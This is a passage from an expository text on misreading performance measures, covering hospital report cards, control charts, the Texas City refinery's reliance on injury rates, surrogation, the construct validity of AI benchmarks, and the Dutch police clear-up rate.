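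In schools, the usual adjustment is to judge pupils by their gains since an earlier test. This helps schools with disadvantaged intakes but makes the figures less reliable. Kane and Staiger estimated how much of the variance in fourth-grade scores between North Carolina schools came from temporary causes, such as chance differences in which pupils were in the grade and one-off events like a dog barking in the car park during the test.

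| Measure | Temporary share, smallest fifth of schools | Temporary share, largest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Pupils' average gain since the previous year | 56% | 34% |
| Change in the average score from one year's pupils to the next | over 80% | over 60% |

The average score looks best in this table partly because a school tends to draw on the same neighbourhood every year, which makes the effect of parents' education on its scores as persistent as the effect of good teaching. High reliability shows that a measure is picking up something stable, which need not be performance. Measuring gains removes part of the neighbourhood effect, though pupils with more educated parents also gained more from year to year. The remaining differences between schools are smaller and the noise is at least as large, so anyone who adopts a fairer measure like this has more reason to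 pool several years of data.

### New York's heart surgery report cards

A measurer can also credit a trend to the scheme that recorded it. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns New York State, which in the late 1980s began collecting data on heart bypass patients and whether they died in hospital. *Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how the state announced every 12 to 18 months which hospitals had done significantly better or worse than the state average, after adjusting for their patients' risk. Supporters cited the fall in risk-adjusted deaths that followed as evidence that the scheme worked, while critics attributed the fall to fuller recording of risk factors.

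*Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) provides the evidence that deaths also fell in Massachusetts, which published nothing. The study covered patients who had surgery in 1990, 1992 and 1994, and included northern New England, where another statewide initiative claimed a fall in deaths. Among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, unadjusted death rates followed broadly similar trends in all these states and in the country as a whole.

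The Medicare figures matter because fuller recording of risk factors cannot change an unadjusted rate. But an unadjusted rate also depends on who has surgery, so the figures do not settle the dispute. If New York's patients had become sicker faster than patients elsewhere, the figures would not show a real gain in New York. Still, the comparison means that the fall in deaths alone is not evidence for publication, and Ghali and colleagues called for direct evaluations of the programmes.

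*Cardiac surgery report cards*, a later review, also notes that deaths fell across the country, including in states without monitoring. It calls a confidential alternative in northern New England highly effective. Surgical teams there visited one another and worked out best practice. The Massachusetts comparison raises the same doubt about that scheme as about New York's.

Cutler and colleagues avoided the problem of national trends by comparing hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. Hospitals that the state had identified as poor performers lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and later improved their risk-adjusted death rates. This is better evidence for the report cards, because a national trend should also affect the other hospitals. But regression to the mean would also produce some improvement after a bad report, so only an improvement larger than that supports the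 report cards.

Publication could have lowered the death rate by prompting some surgeons to stop operating. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. It found no link between a hospital's or surgeon's performance and later market share, which fits poorly with the loss of patients that Cutler and colleagues observed. Surgeons may also have avoided patients who were likely to die. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* describes evidence that doctors and hospitals avoided operating on sicker patients, who then had more heart failure and repeated heart attacks. Turning patients away is a response by the people being measured, but an official who credits the resulting fall in deaths to better surgery is also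 misreading the figures.

Massachusetts also adopted public reporting later. *Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes* covers the state's experience from 2003 to 2014. Massachusetts can't serve as a comparison state without public reporting for those years.

Some analysts linked rapid gains in maths scores in North Carolina and Texas to the states' prominent accountability systems. Kane and Staiger replied that North Carolina's scores rose no faster between 1996 and 1999, when it introduced financial incentives, than in the three years before. Ohio had made impressive gains without tying money to scores, while Kentucky, which had adopted accountability early, had improved at about the national rate. Kane and Staiger accepted that the policies might have worked, but the trend alone could not show it.

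### Control charts

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart to help factory managers decide which faults to investigate. It commonly plots a figure month by month, with a centre line at the average and a control line on either side, usually two or three standard deviations away. Results between the control lines probably reflect common causes, the ordinary variation of the process. A result outside them suggests a special cause worth looking for. For the twenty hospitals, control lines at three standard errors would lie at about 0.4% and 9.6%, so neither the hospital at 2% nor the one at 8% would stand out. When hospitals differ in size, the lines get closer together as the number of patients grows, producing a funnel chart.

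Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017), in *Considering Chance in Quality and Safety Performance Measures*, checked whether English hospital boards received charts that indicated the role of chance. They chose 30 of 163 NHS trusts at random and took one set of board papers from each, spread over the year to April 2014. The papers contained 589 charts on quality and safety. Only 88 (15%) gave any indication of chance, 72 with control lines and 16 with error bars. Thirteen boards received no chart of either kind in the sampled papers. Only six of the 72 control charts stated where the lines were.

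One trust's chart of readmissions peaked in December, and a board member would naturally have asked about it. When Schmidtke and colleagues redrew the chart with control lines at three standard deviations, the peak fell within the range of chance and a low figure in May became more noticeable. Their survey covers what boards received, not what they concluded, and some boards had committees that may have seen more. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, an interviewee described how a change that was only common-cause variation would raise a red flag and alarm the board.

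NHS England, which oversees the service, has since promoted control charts through its Making Data Count training programme. Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, paired ten hospitals that had taken the training with ten similar ones that had not. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals' board papers, but only from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others. After allowing for the different starting points, Kudrna and colleagues estimated that the trained hospitals used control charts nine times as much as the others. They thought a general rise in the use of control charts was unlikely to explain the result.

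A later randomised trial, *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024), gave a different answer. It assigned 16 hospitals to immediate training or a waiting list, and one dropped out. The share of quality and safety charts that used the method rose by 30 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 29 points in those still waiting. Anyone who had followed only the trained hospitals could have credited the training with the whole increase. Schmidtke and colleagues suspect that the method was already spreading, because summary icons specific to the programme had appeared in the waiting hospitals' papers. The trial was too small to show that the training was useless. After adjustment for starting levels, the result was compatible with anything from a 34-point advantage for the waiting list to a 52-point advantage for the training.

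Schmidtke and colleagues cite two earlier randomised trials in which control charts reduced hospital-acquired infections and adverse events in surgery. In both, an outside organisation produced the charts, so the results may not apply to hospitals that make their own.

### Whether allowing for chance excuses poor performers

A measurer who allows for chance will sometimes miss a poor hospital. Suppose that one of the twenty hospitals has a true death rate of 8%, so that six more of its 200 patients die each year than would die at the others. With control lines at three standard errors, it would stand out only in a year with 20 or more deaths, and the chance of that is less than one in five. In most years its managers could truthfully say that their results were within the normal range. Shrinkage would also make the hospital look better than it is, since it would turn a reported rate of 8%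 into an estimate of 5.9%, two points too low.

However, a hospital whose result falls inside the control lines may still not be average, and more data make a difference easier to detect. Over five years this hospital would treat 1,000 patients, and the control lines would narrow to about 2.9% and 7.1%. A hospital with a true rate of 8% would then have a more than 80% chance of crossing the upper line. By that time thirty extra patients would have died, so waiting for firmer evidence also does harm.

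The measurer can also act on weaker evidence. With control lines at two standard errors, the poor hospital would stand out in a little over two years out of five, but there would also be roughly one false alarm a year among twenty average hospitals, and more if the figures do not follow a bell curve. Schmidtke and colleagues argue that the right position for the lines depends on the cost of investigating and the cost of failing to investigate, which is a judgement that statistics cannot settle.

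The harm from a false alarm depends on what the measurer does next. It may waste only a few days if it leads to a visit, but it can end a career if it leads to a dismissal. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) describes methods that England's health regulator used for three tasks: giving trusts an annual rating, choosing which to inspect, and watching for early signs of trouble. A figure too uncertain to justify a poor rating may still be a good reason to inspect.

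Patients need even less certainty. Someone choosing between two equally convenient hospitals gains from any real information and loses little by acting on a weak signal. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* found that people who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. This counts against the argument of two critics of report cards, cited by Goddard and colleagues, that by the time the ratings came out, readers could have little confidence that they still applied.

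Allowing for chance can also strengthen the case against a poor performer. Marshall and Spiegelhalter allowed for chance when they ranked fertility clinics and still put King's College Hospital in the bottom quarter, so the hospital could not easily blame luck. It could still have argued that its patients were harder to treat than the adjustment assumed, and answering that would have required better information about the patients.

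## Taking a measure for something it does not measure

Even after allowing for luck and for how ill the patients were, a health authority can misread a hospital's death rate by treating it as a measure of something else. A low death rate after heart surgery is good evidence about the heart surgeons, weak evidence about the maternity ward and no evidence about whether the fire doors open. Ten more years of data would make the rate more precise, but would not make it evidence about the fire doors.

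### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem early, because nobody can observe a personality directly to check a personality test against it. They call what a test is supposed to measure a construct, and they say a test has construct validity if it does measure that construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

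Suppose a country tested its drivers only with a written test. The test would look reasonable because all the questions would concern driving (face validity), but its content validity would be poor because it would not test steering or braking. Officials could check its predictive validity by seeing whether people with high marks went on to have fewer crashes. If the test measures driving ability, its marks should also agree with those that examiners give on the road (convergent validity), and agree less with marks in tests of other things, such as reading (discriminant validity). If it ranked people in nearly the same order as a reading test, it would mainly be measuring reading. High reliability would not reveal this mistake, because reading ability is stable too and a test of it can also give consistent marks.

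A measure's validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) follows a tradition in educational measurement that attributes validity to a proposed interpretation and use of scores, and not to the test alone. A river gauge is valid for judging flood risk, but an official who used a working gauge to judge whether the water was safe to drink would be making a mistake.

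### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, the third-largest in the United States, restarted a distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower without drawing any off, contrary to the written procedure. Alarms and instruments gave false indications. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed, relief valves opened, and fuel shot out of a drum with a stack open to the air, then exploded at about 1:20. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the drum, and injured another 180.

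The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) identified BP's poor methods of measuring safety as one underlying cause of the explosion. BP took the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was controlling the risk of a major accident.

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about falls, trips and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) explains that most injuries come from personal safety hazards, so injury statistics mostly reflect how well a company manages those hazards. The paper notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge the safety of flights by how often staff miss work through injury. It also cites an argument that people confuse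 the two kinds of safety because many commentators have misread the Heinrich triangle, a diagram of minor and major accidents, as showing that minor accidents are precursors of major ones.

A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of a major explosion rises. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 injuries a year from falls and vehicles, or 1 per 100 workers. Better habits then cut these injuries to 10, while neglected maintenance raises the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1% to 10%. In nine years out of ten there will be no explosion, and the managers will see that the injury rate has halved. They could calculate a correct confidence interval for that rate even though the refinery had become far more dangerous.

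BP's figure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. It excludes deaths, so the three people who died at Texas City in 2004 did not raise it. For 2003 and 2004 it was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan. Safety made up 10% of the bonus, compared with 50% for cost.

The refinery also had figures that bore on process safety, most of which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found moving the other way.

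| Indicator at Texas City | What it showed | How BP used it |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004 | Sole safety measure in the bonus plan |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Up from 399 a year to 607 between 2002 and 2004 | Staff tracked it, but managers did not manage by it |
| Process safety tasks completed on time | Down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90% | Dropped from the bonus formula in 2003 |
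| Losses from process accidents | $136 million by August 2004, over 90% of the total for all BP's refining | The process safety manager presented it to plant managers |
| Time that equipment was available to run | Worse each year from 2002; last of 29 Gulf Coast refineries in 2004 | One of the site's goals |

Late in 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found exceptional fear of a catastrophe. Workers thought that managers were "too worried about seat belts". A refinery business plan dated eight days before the explosion predicted that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days after the plan's date, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, according to its vice president for safety in refining, because injury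 rates had improved.

They could have learned from BP's own experience that figures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. In 2004, three senior BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published this among the lessons from three accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

BP also set up an outside inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. It was instructed not to look for the cause of the explosion or assign blame, so its findings concern BP's five American refineries in general. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for acceptable process safety, which gave it false confidence. BP had tracked some of the right figures, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. The panel added that BP was not alone in relying on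 injury rates. Government workplace safety inspectors concentrated on sites with high injury rates, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought this had drawn attention away from places like Texas City.

### Whether anybody had to cheat

Some people at Texas City probably hid problems. The business plan that predicted a death also warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". A BP team that investigated a fire in March 2004 concluded that the incentives there might encourage people to conceal mistakes. The Baker Panel thought incidents and near misses probably went unreported. Bonuses depended on the injury rate, so some workers may have kept quiet about injuries as well.

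But the misreading did not depend on any of this. If every worker had reported every sprain, BP's count of sprains would have been accurate but would still have shown nothing about the level of liquid in a tower. By the river test, then, the central error was the measurer's. The panel also accepted that BP's personal safety had really improved, which makes it harder to attribute the good figures to concealment.

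In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument in more than three quarters of the tower's startups. Operators did not report this. The refinery's computers recorded it, but managers did not look at the records.

Staff did respond to BP's choice of measure in one way. The process safety manager said that they had completed fewer safety tasks on time since BP dropped on-time completion from the bonus formula. This was tunnel vision, and it made the refinery more dangerous, but it didn't create the belief that injury rates measured process safety.

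The effect of the belief itself is harder to judge. BP had ordered budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and again for 2005, and managers knew before the startup that some of the tower's instruments were faulty. Executives who cut budgets after hearing about three deaths might have cut them whatever the indicators showed. The injury rate may have misled them or only given them a reason to believe what they already preferred to.

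### Counting leaks instead of injuries

The obvious remedy is to count events that resemble the accident to be prevented. *Thinking about process safety indicators* argues that these events must be relevant to the hazard and frequent enough at the site to give a meaningful rate. Explosions are too rare, but Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year. The paper also criticises the Baker Panel for suggesting at one point that BP's mistake was to rely on "lagging" indicators, which record failures after they happen, instead of "leading" ones, such as overdue inspections. But the panel itself recommended counting leaks, which is also a lagging indicator, so the problem with the injury rate was that it recorded the wrong kind of failure.

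In April 2010 the oil industry published a standard that sorts process safety indicators into four tiers, from serious releases down to measures for use within a single plant. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, counts the standard among the improvements that followed the disaster. The Board was less favorable in 2012, when its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* found that events in the top two tiers, the only ones defined uniformly enough to compare sites, would probably be too few to judge a single site or even many whole companies. A manager who switches from counting injuries to counting serious leaks therefore gets a more valid measure of process safety, but chance affects it more.

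### Surrogation

As injury rates fell, BP's executives said they thought safety was heading in the right direction, as if safety and the injury rate were the same thing. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) defines it as managers losing sight of the construct a measure represents and acting as though the measure were the construct. Suppose a shop wants happy customers and tracks a satisfaction survey. A manager who surrogates no longer notices the difference between a high score and a happy customer, whereas one who games the survey knows the difference and pursues the score anyway.

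Choi, Hecht and Tayler had already studied the effect of pay in *Lost in translation* (2012). In its two experiments, managers tended to use measures as surrogates for a strategy, but did so less when their pay depended on several measures of the same construct instead of one. The 2013 study varied managers' involvement in choosing the strategy, and those who took part surrogated less, perhaps because they had to think about the goal before anyone gave them a number for it. Later work, including *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019), has looked at an organisation's culture alongside its pay scheme.

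These experiments studied managers who were judged by a measure, so they apply only indirectly to the people who use a measure to judge others. In a large company, though, the same people are often in both positions. BP wrote safety targets into the personal contracts of group executives as well as refinery managers, so the executives who judged Texas City by its injury figures had a stake in the same kind of figure.

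BP's case also suggests a limit to basing pay on several measures. Its performance contracts included four safety measures: deaths, days away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents. All four concerned personal safety, so a manager could have weighed each one properly and still learned nothing about the tower.

### Choosing the more flattering indicator

Using several measures creates another difficulty when they disagree. In 2004 an interviewer asked Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, why the company should not replace its leadership as it had in 1984, when its share price was sagging and it faced a possible takeover. Eisner said the two years were not comparable, and pointed to record film revenues, the theme parks, cash flow and the balance sheet.

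*Reluctant to change* (Audia and Brion, 2006) opens with this interview, then tests two theories of what managers do when a primary indicator and a less important one diverge. The first is that people attend to whatever is going wrong, so a manager whose primary indicator is poor will concentrate on it and ignore a good secondary one, while a manager whose primary indicator is good will turn to a secondary one that is poor. The second is that people protect their image of themselves as competent, so managers will take comfort in a good secondary indicator when the primary one is poor, and will not worry about a poor secondary indicator when the primary one is good. An unbiased manager would give the secondary indicator the same weight in every case.

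Audia and Brion ran a field study and an experiment in which participants played a manager who received a primary and a secondary indicator. Both studies supported the theory of self-protection. Decision makers gave weight to the secondary indicator only when it was good and the primary one was poor, and in that case they made fewer changes.

Texas City fits the other half of the pattern. The injury rate was the figure that counted towards bonuses, and it was good. The leaks and overdue tasks were secondary, and the executives did not act on them. A single case cannot show that they were trying to protect themselves, since people who misunderstood process safety would have behaved the same way.

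The finding complicates the advice to use several measures. If a manager has five unrelated indicators, each as likely to be above standard as below it, the chance that all five are below is 1 in 32. A manager who will accept any good figure can therefore find one about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for a single indicator. A measurer can limit this freedom by deciding, before the results arrive, how much each indicator counts. That helps only if the weights are sensible. BP's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, for example, gave process safety a weight of zero.

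### Reading figures through prior beliefs

A politician reading figures about a nursing home has less of a personal image to protect than a manager reading about their own work, but may have a political belief to defend. If 160 of 200 families are satisfied with a public home and 45 of 50 with a private one, the public home has more satisfied families but the private home has the higher satisfaction rate, 90% against 80%. A politician who favours private services has a reason to work out these percentages, but one who favours public services may stop at the counts.

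Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2015), in *Interpreting Performance Information*, found that people's prior beliefs bias their interpretation even of objective, unambiguous performance data. Better presentation may therefore not be enough to prevent misinterpretation. Brogaard, Madsen and Petersen (2024), in *Interpreting performance information*, repeated the design with public, non-profit and for-profit providers of two services, one of them nursing homes. Citizens' preferences for one sector again affected how they read the figures. The entry *Interpreting Performance Information* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only this replication and records it as successful.

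Baekgaard and several co-authors then studied people who use such figures in office. *Role of evidence in politics* (2019) reports randomised survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, which the researchers compared with similar experiments on citizens. As expected, the politicians' attitudes biased their reading of the figures. The researchers had also predicted that more evidence would weaken the influence of those attitudes, but it grew stronger as they supplied more.

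Another Danish study, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, gave local politicians and members of the public information about schools and care for the elderly, and asked them to evaluate public and private providers. Politicians proved more resistant than the public to attempts to reduce their bias. This is discouraging because politicians decide which services to fund and which measures to publish.

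Still, a survey may exaggerate the problem. A politician answering a questionnaire faces no consequences for a wrong answer, and in office would usually have advisers who could work out a percentage. *Public Service Users' Responses to Performance Information* (Damgaard and James, 2024) points out that researchers have largely neglected the people who use the services. A family choosing a nursing home has more reason than most to want the right answer. These experiments show a bias in reading figures that are relevant to the question. They do not show that prior beliefs would lead someone to take an injury rate for a measure of explosion risk, though the bias would make such a mistake about validity harder to correct.

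### What AI benchmarks measure

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, customers and governments use the scores to judge how capable or how safe a language model is. Like personality test scores, benchmark scores are valid only if they measure what people use them to judge.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts recorded each benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring method, and what its makers claimed. GSM8K, for example, was meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and it used school word problems and counted the answers that matched exactly. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most did not allow for chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured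 what it was meant to measure. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness.

In 27.0% of cases, benchmark makers also relied at least partly on whatever existing data was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is poor evidence of how a model handles harder ones.

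These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who examined the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A benchmark may also be valid even if its makers offered no evidence of it, but someone has to compare the scores to find out.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and set aside eight that gave unusable rankings or barely separated the models. They then checked how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. This method can show when a test measures something other than what its makers say it does, such as a written driving test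 that measures reading.

| Comparison | What accurate labels would lead one to expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests | Similar rankings | Often weak agreement, with some correlations below zero |
| Reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks | Less agreement across the two groups than within each | About as much agreement across as within |
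| Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones | Different rankings | Strongly opposed rankings |
| Gender bias in one benchmark and gender bias in another | More agreement than between gender and racial bias in the same benchmark | Less agreement |

The third row shows a success, because tests of excessive refusal and ordinary refusal tests do capture different behaviour. Researchers created the former because a model that refuses everything would do well on the latter. The last row suggests that the design of a bias benchmark can affect the ranking more than the group it concerns does. Desai and colleagues also separated benchmarks that use an AI model as the judge from the rest, and found that a shared scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks but a shared concept did not.

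Readers can mistake poor reasoning for bias in scores on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might answer "John" because it stereotypes men or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (difference in average correlation 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

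Desai and colleagues found that this score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A developer could improve the score by making a model better at reasoning, and a customer could conclude that the model had become less prejudiced. This could happen without anyone training the model on BBQ or trying to deceive anyone.

However, the correlations have other possible explanations. More capable models might really be less biased, in which case BBQ could be right and some of the other bias benchmarks wrong. Safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because "safety" covers several different things, each of which deserves its own measure. Desai and colleagues do not treat this weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are poorly constructed.

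Strong agreement between two measures can also mislead. Height and vocabulary rise together among children aged four to sixteen, but height is not a measure of vocabulary. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large models tend to do better at most things. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could therefore rank the models alike while measuring different abilities. Desai and colleagues did not control for this general difference in ability, though they recommend that future studies do so. Their main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so the results are not confined to one generation of models.

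Even a valid benchmark may not support the conclusion a buyer wants to draw. Reynolds describes companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools looked up real documents before answering. A later evaluation found that the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. That figure measures the tools' output before lawyers check it, so a law firm that wants to know how many errors will reach its clients has to measure the checked work.

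## How measures go out of date while still in use

A suitable measure can become unsuitable when the work changes, even if the measurer changes nothing. One example is the day-case rate, the share of a department's admitted patients who have an operation and go home the same day. It goes out of date when gynaecologists start treating simple cases in an outpatient clinic.

Suppose a department admits 1,000 patients a year, 600 as day cases and 400 for at least one night, so its day-case rate is 60%. It then moves the 300 simplest day cases to the outpatient clinic. It now admits 700 patients, 300 of them as day cases, so its rate falls to 43%. Nobody stays in hospital longer than before, and 300 people no longer need to be admitted.

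"Ossification" refers both to the outdated measure, which Smith had in mind when he looked for a cause, and to the paralysis of the department, which Goddard and Smith put in their definition. The outdated measure causes the paralysis only if the doctors care about the day-case rate. If the health authority rewards a high rate, for example, the doctors lose by adopting the new technique, so they may go on admitting patients who do not need to be admitted.

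Paralysis can also set in when a measure is up to date. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe how closely monitored staff learn which parts of their work matter to the people judging them and put all their effort into those parts. Eventually they care only that the work looks efficient. Revising the measure would not help much, because the staff would soon organise themselves around the new one. In the gynaecology case, however, a small revision would be enough. If the authority counted everyone treated without an overnight stay, including outpatients, the department would score 60% both before and after the change. The measure would no longer penalise the new technique, though it would not reward it either.

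### Four ways a measure runs down

In 1994 Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described what they called the performance paradox, a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. They attributed it to the way measures tend to run down, gradually losing the power to distinguish good performers from bad. Van Thiel and Leeuw summarise the four processes that Meyer and Gupta held responsible. The examples in the table are illustrative, except the one about waiting times, which van Thiel and Leeuw take from Smith.

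| Process | What happens | Example | Needs gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive learning | Everybody gets better at the work, so there are few poor performers left to detect | All surgical teams adopt the same safe technique | No |
| Perverse learning | People learn what the measure covers and improve the figure without improving the work | Hospitals postpone first consultations because the official waiting time starts there | Yes |
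| Selection | Better performers replace poor ones | A health authority closes its worst units | No |
| Suppression | People ignore differences in performance | Inspectors grade schools only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and nearly all are satisfactory | No |

Positive learning can ruin a ranking even though everyone involved has done well. Suppose a city gives its schools a reading test. The schools' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The test's reliability, the share of the variation that reflects real differences, is

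10² ÷ (10² + 2²) ≈ 0.96.

Over the next ten years the weaker schools learn from the stronger ones, until the true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point. The test has not changed and chance still adds as much noise as before, but the reliability is now

1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2.

If an official compares two randomly chosen schools, the one with the higher score is actually better about 94% of the time at the start, but only 65% at the end. The Hardball Times' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* describes the same effect in baseball, where a narrower spread in talent leads to more regression toward the mean. The school that comes top after ten years should expect to lose about four fifths of its lead the following year.

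The test no longer ranks schools well, but it can still check whether they reach a fixed standard. If the average score has risen from 60 to 85, an official can be confident that every school is above 70, because noise of 2 points could hardly hide a shortfall that large. The official's only mistake is to keep using the test to publish a league table.

Selection would have reduced reliability much more slowly. If scores followed a bell curve and the city had closed every school with a below-average score, the true standard deviation would have fallen from 10 to about 6, and the reliability to about 0.90.

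Perverse learning is harder to detect because it need not lower a measure's reliability at all. After the NHS agreed that nobody should wait more than two years for an operation, average waiting times appeared to fall because hospitals had moved part of the wait to before the first consultation, where it did not count. If some hospitals were consistently better at this than others, their figures would differ consistently too, and a statistician would find the measure highly reliable. Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, argues that improvement in a measure usually shrinks the differences between performers, whether or not their performance improves. Meyer adds that it can be difficult to tell whether performance has improved along with the measure, because the performance a firm wants lies in the future and nobody can measure it yet.

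Baseball offers an unusually clean case of shrinking variation because players can't raise their batting averages by reporting them differently. A batting average is the share of a batter's attempts that produce a hit. According to Leonard (1995), in *The decline of the .400 Hitter*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's data showed that the general level had stayed about the same since the founding of the National League, while the spread between players had narrowed. Gould took this as an example of a general rule that variation declines as a system stabilises. Meyer's book also tracks the spread of batting averages, along with hospital stays and emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants.

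### The Dutch clear-up rate

Meyer and Gupta's four processes all concern performers or the people who judge them. A measure can also go out of date because of third parties. This happened to the Dutch police's traditional measure, the clear-up rate, which is the number of crimes they solved in a year divided by the number they recorded that year. *Productiviteitstrends bij de politie* (Urlings, 2012), a study of police productivity since 1955, puts the rate at 65% in 1955 and 18% at the time of the Police Act of 1993. *Meer misdrijven opgehelderd in 2001* (2002), from the national statistics office (CBS), gives 16.3% for 1997 and 15.4% for 2001. Anyone who took these figures at face value would conclude that the police had become much worse at their job.

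In 1999 Caspar Wiebrens and S. Essers published an article in a Dutch police journal whose title translates as "Abolish the clear-up rate". They had found that the police were catching more offenders while the rate fell. Wiebrens and Essers gave two explanations, according to van Thiel and Leeuw. First, crime had become more violent, but the rate counted serious and minor crimes equally. A force that moved detectives from shoplifting to serious assaults would probably solve fewer crimes, so its rate would fall. Second, the police were arresting more groups who had committed a crime together, such as vandals, which lowered the average number of crimes per offender.

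When the police arrest more suspects in groups, the clear-up rate can fall even as arrests rise. Suppose that the police record 1,000 crimes a year and arrest 100 burglars, each responsible for two of them. They solve 200 crimes, a clear-up rate of 20%. Some years later they again record 1,000 crimes, but now they arrest 150 vandals in 50 groups of three, and each group is responsible for three crimes. They solve 150 crimes, a rate of 15%. Arrests have risen by half and the rate has fallen by a quarter because criminals have changed their behaviour, even though the police have recorded everything honestly and have not tried to influence the figure. Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the indicator, rather than the police, was performing badly, and that the police should replace it.

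*Celdagen zeggen meer over doelmatigheid politie* (Wiebrens, 2002) presented a replacement measure that the Dutch prosecution service had developed. The measure weights each suspect the police send to prosecutors by the average sentence for the offence between 1995 and 2001. Rape counts as 550 days in a cell and serious assault as 60.7. Fines and community service are converted into days at a standard rate. A force's score is its total days divided by its budget units, the shares in which the ministry distributes police money.

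Weighting cases by seriousness changes the comparison considerably. In 2001 the police in Groningen, in the rural north, sent prosecutors 5.6 suspects per budget unit, 65% more than the 3.4 sent by the police in Rotterdam. But Rotterdam's cases were more serious, and Groningen led by only about 20% when output was measured in cell days.

Police efficiency still fell by the new measure. Between 1996 and 2001 their budget units increased by 17% and their total of cell days by only 3%, so output per unit fell by 12%. The clear-up rate, which Wiebrens considered completely unsuitable, had also been falling for most of that time. Anyone who had read it as a sign of declining efficiency would have been right, but only by luck, because the rate would also have fallen if the same police had met more violence and more groups of vandals. Wiebrens's measure covers only detection, and Wiebrens noted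 that the police might have been doing more or better work in areas such as helping victims, on which there was almost no information. The measure could also go out of date, because its weights suited a period in which the severity of Dutch judges had not changed, and they would need recalculating if it did.

The government chose a simpler figure. Its 2002 safety plan asked the 25 regional forces to send prosecutors 40,000 more suspects. A count of suspects treats a shoplifter the same as a rapist, which was one of Wiebrens's objections to the clear-up rate. The target also gave forces a reason to look for easy cases. In a later article, Wiebrens checked whether they had done so in 2003. Outside Rotterdam, the average seriousness of cases had fallen by slightly more than 1%, less than the usual change from year to year. About a quarter of the forces might have been padding their numbers,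 but the practice was not widespread.

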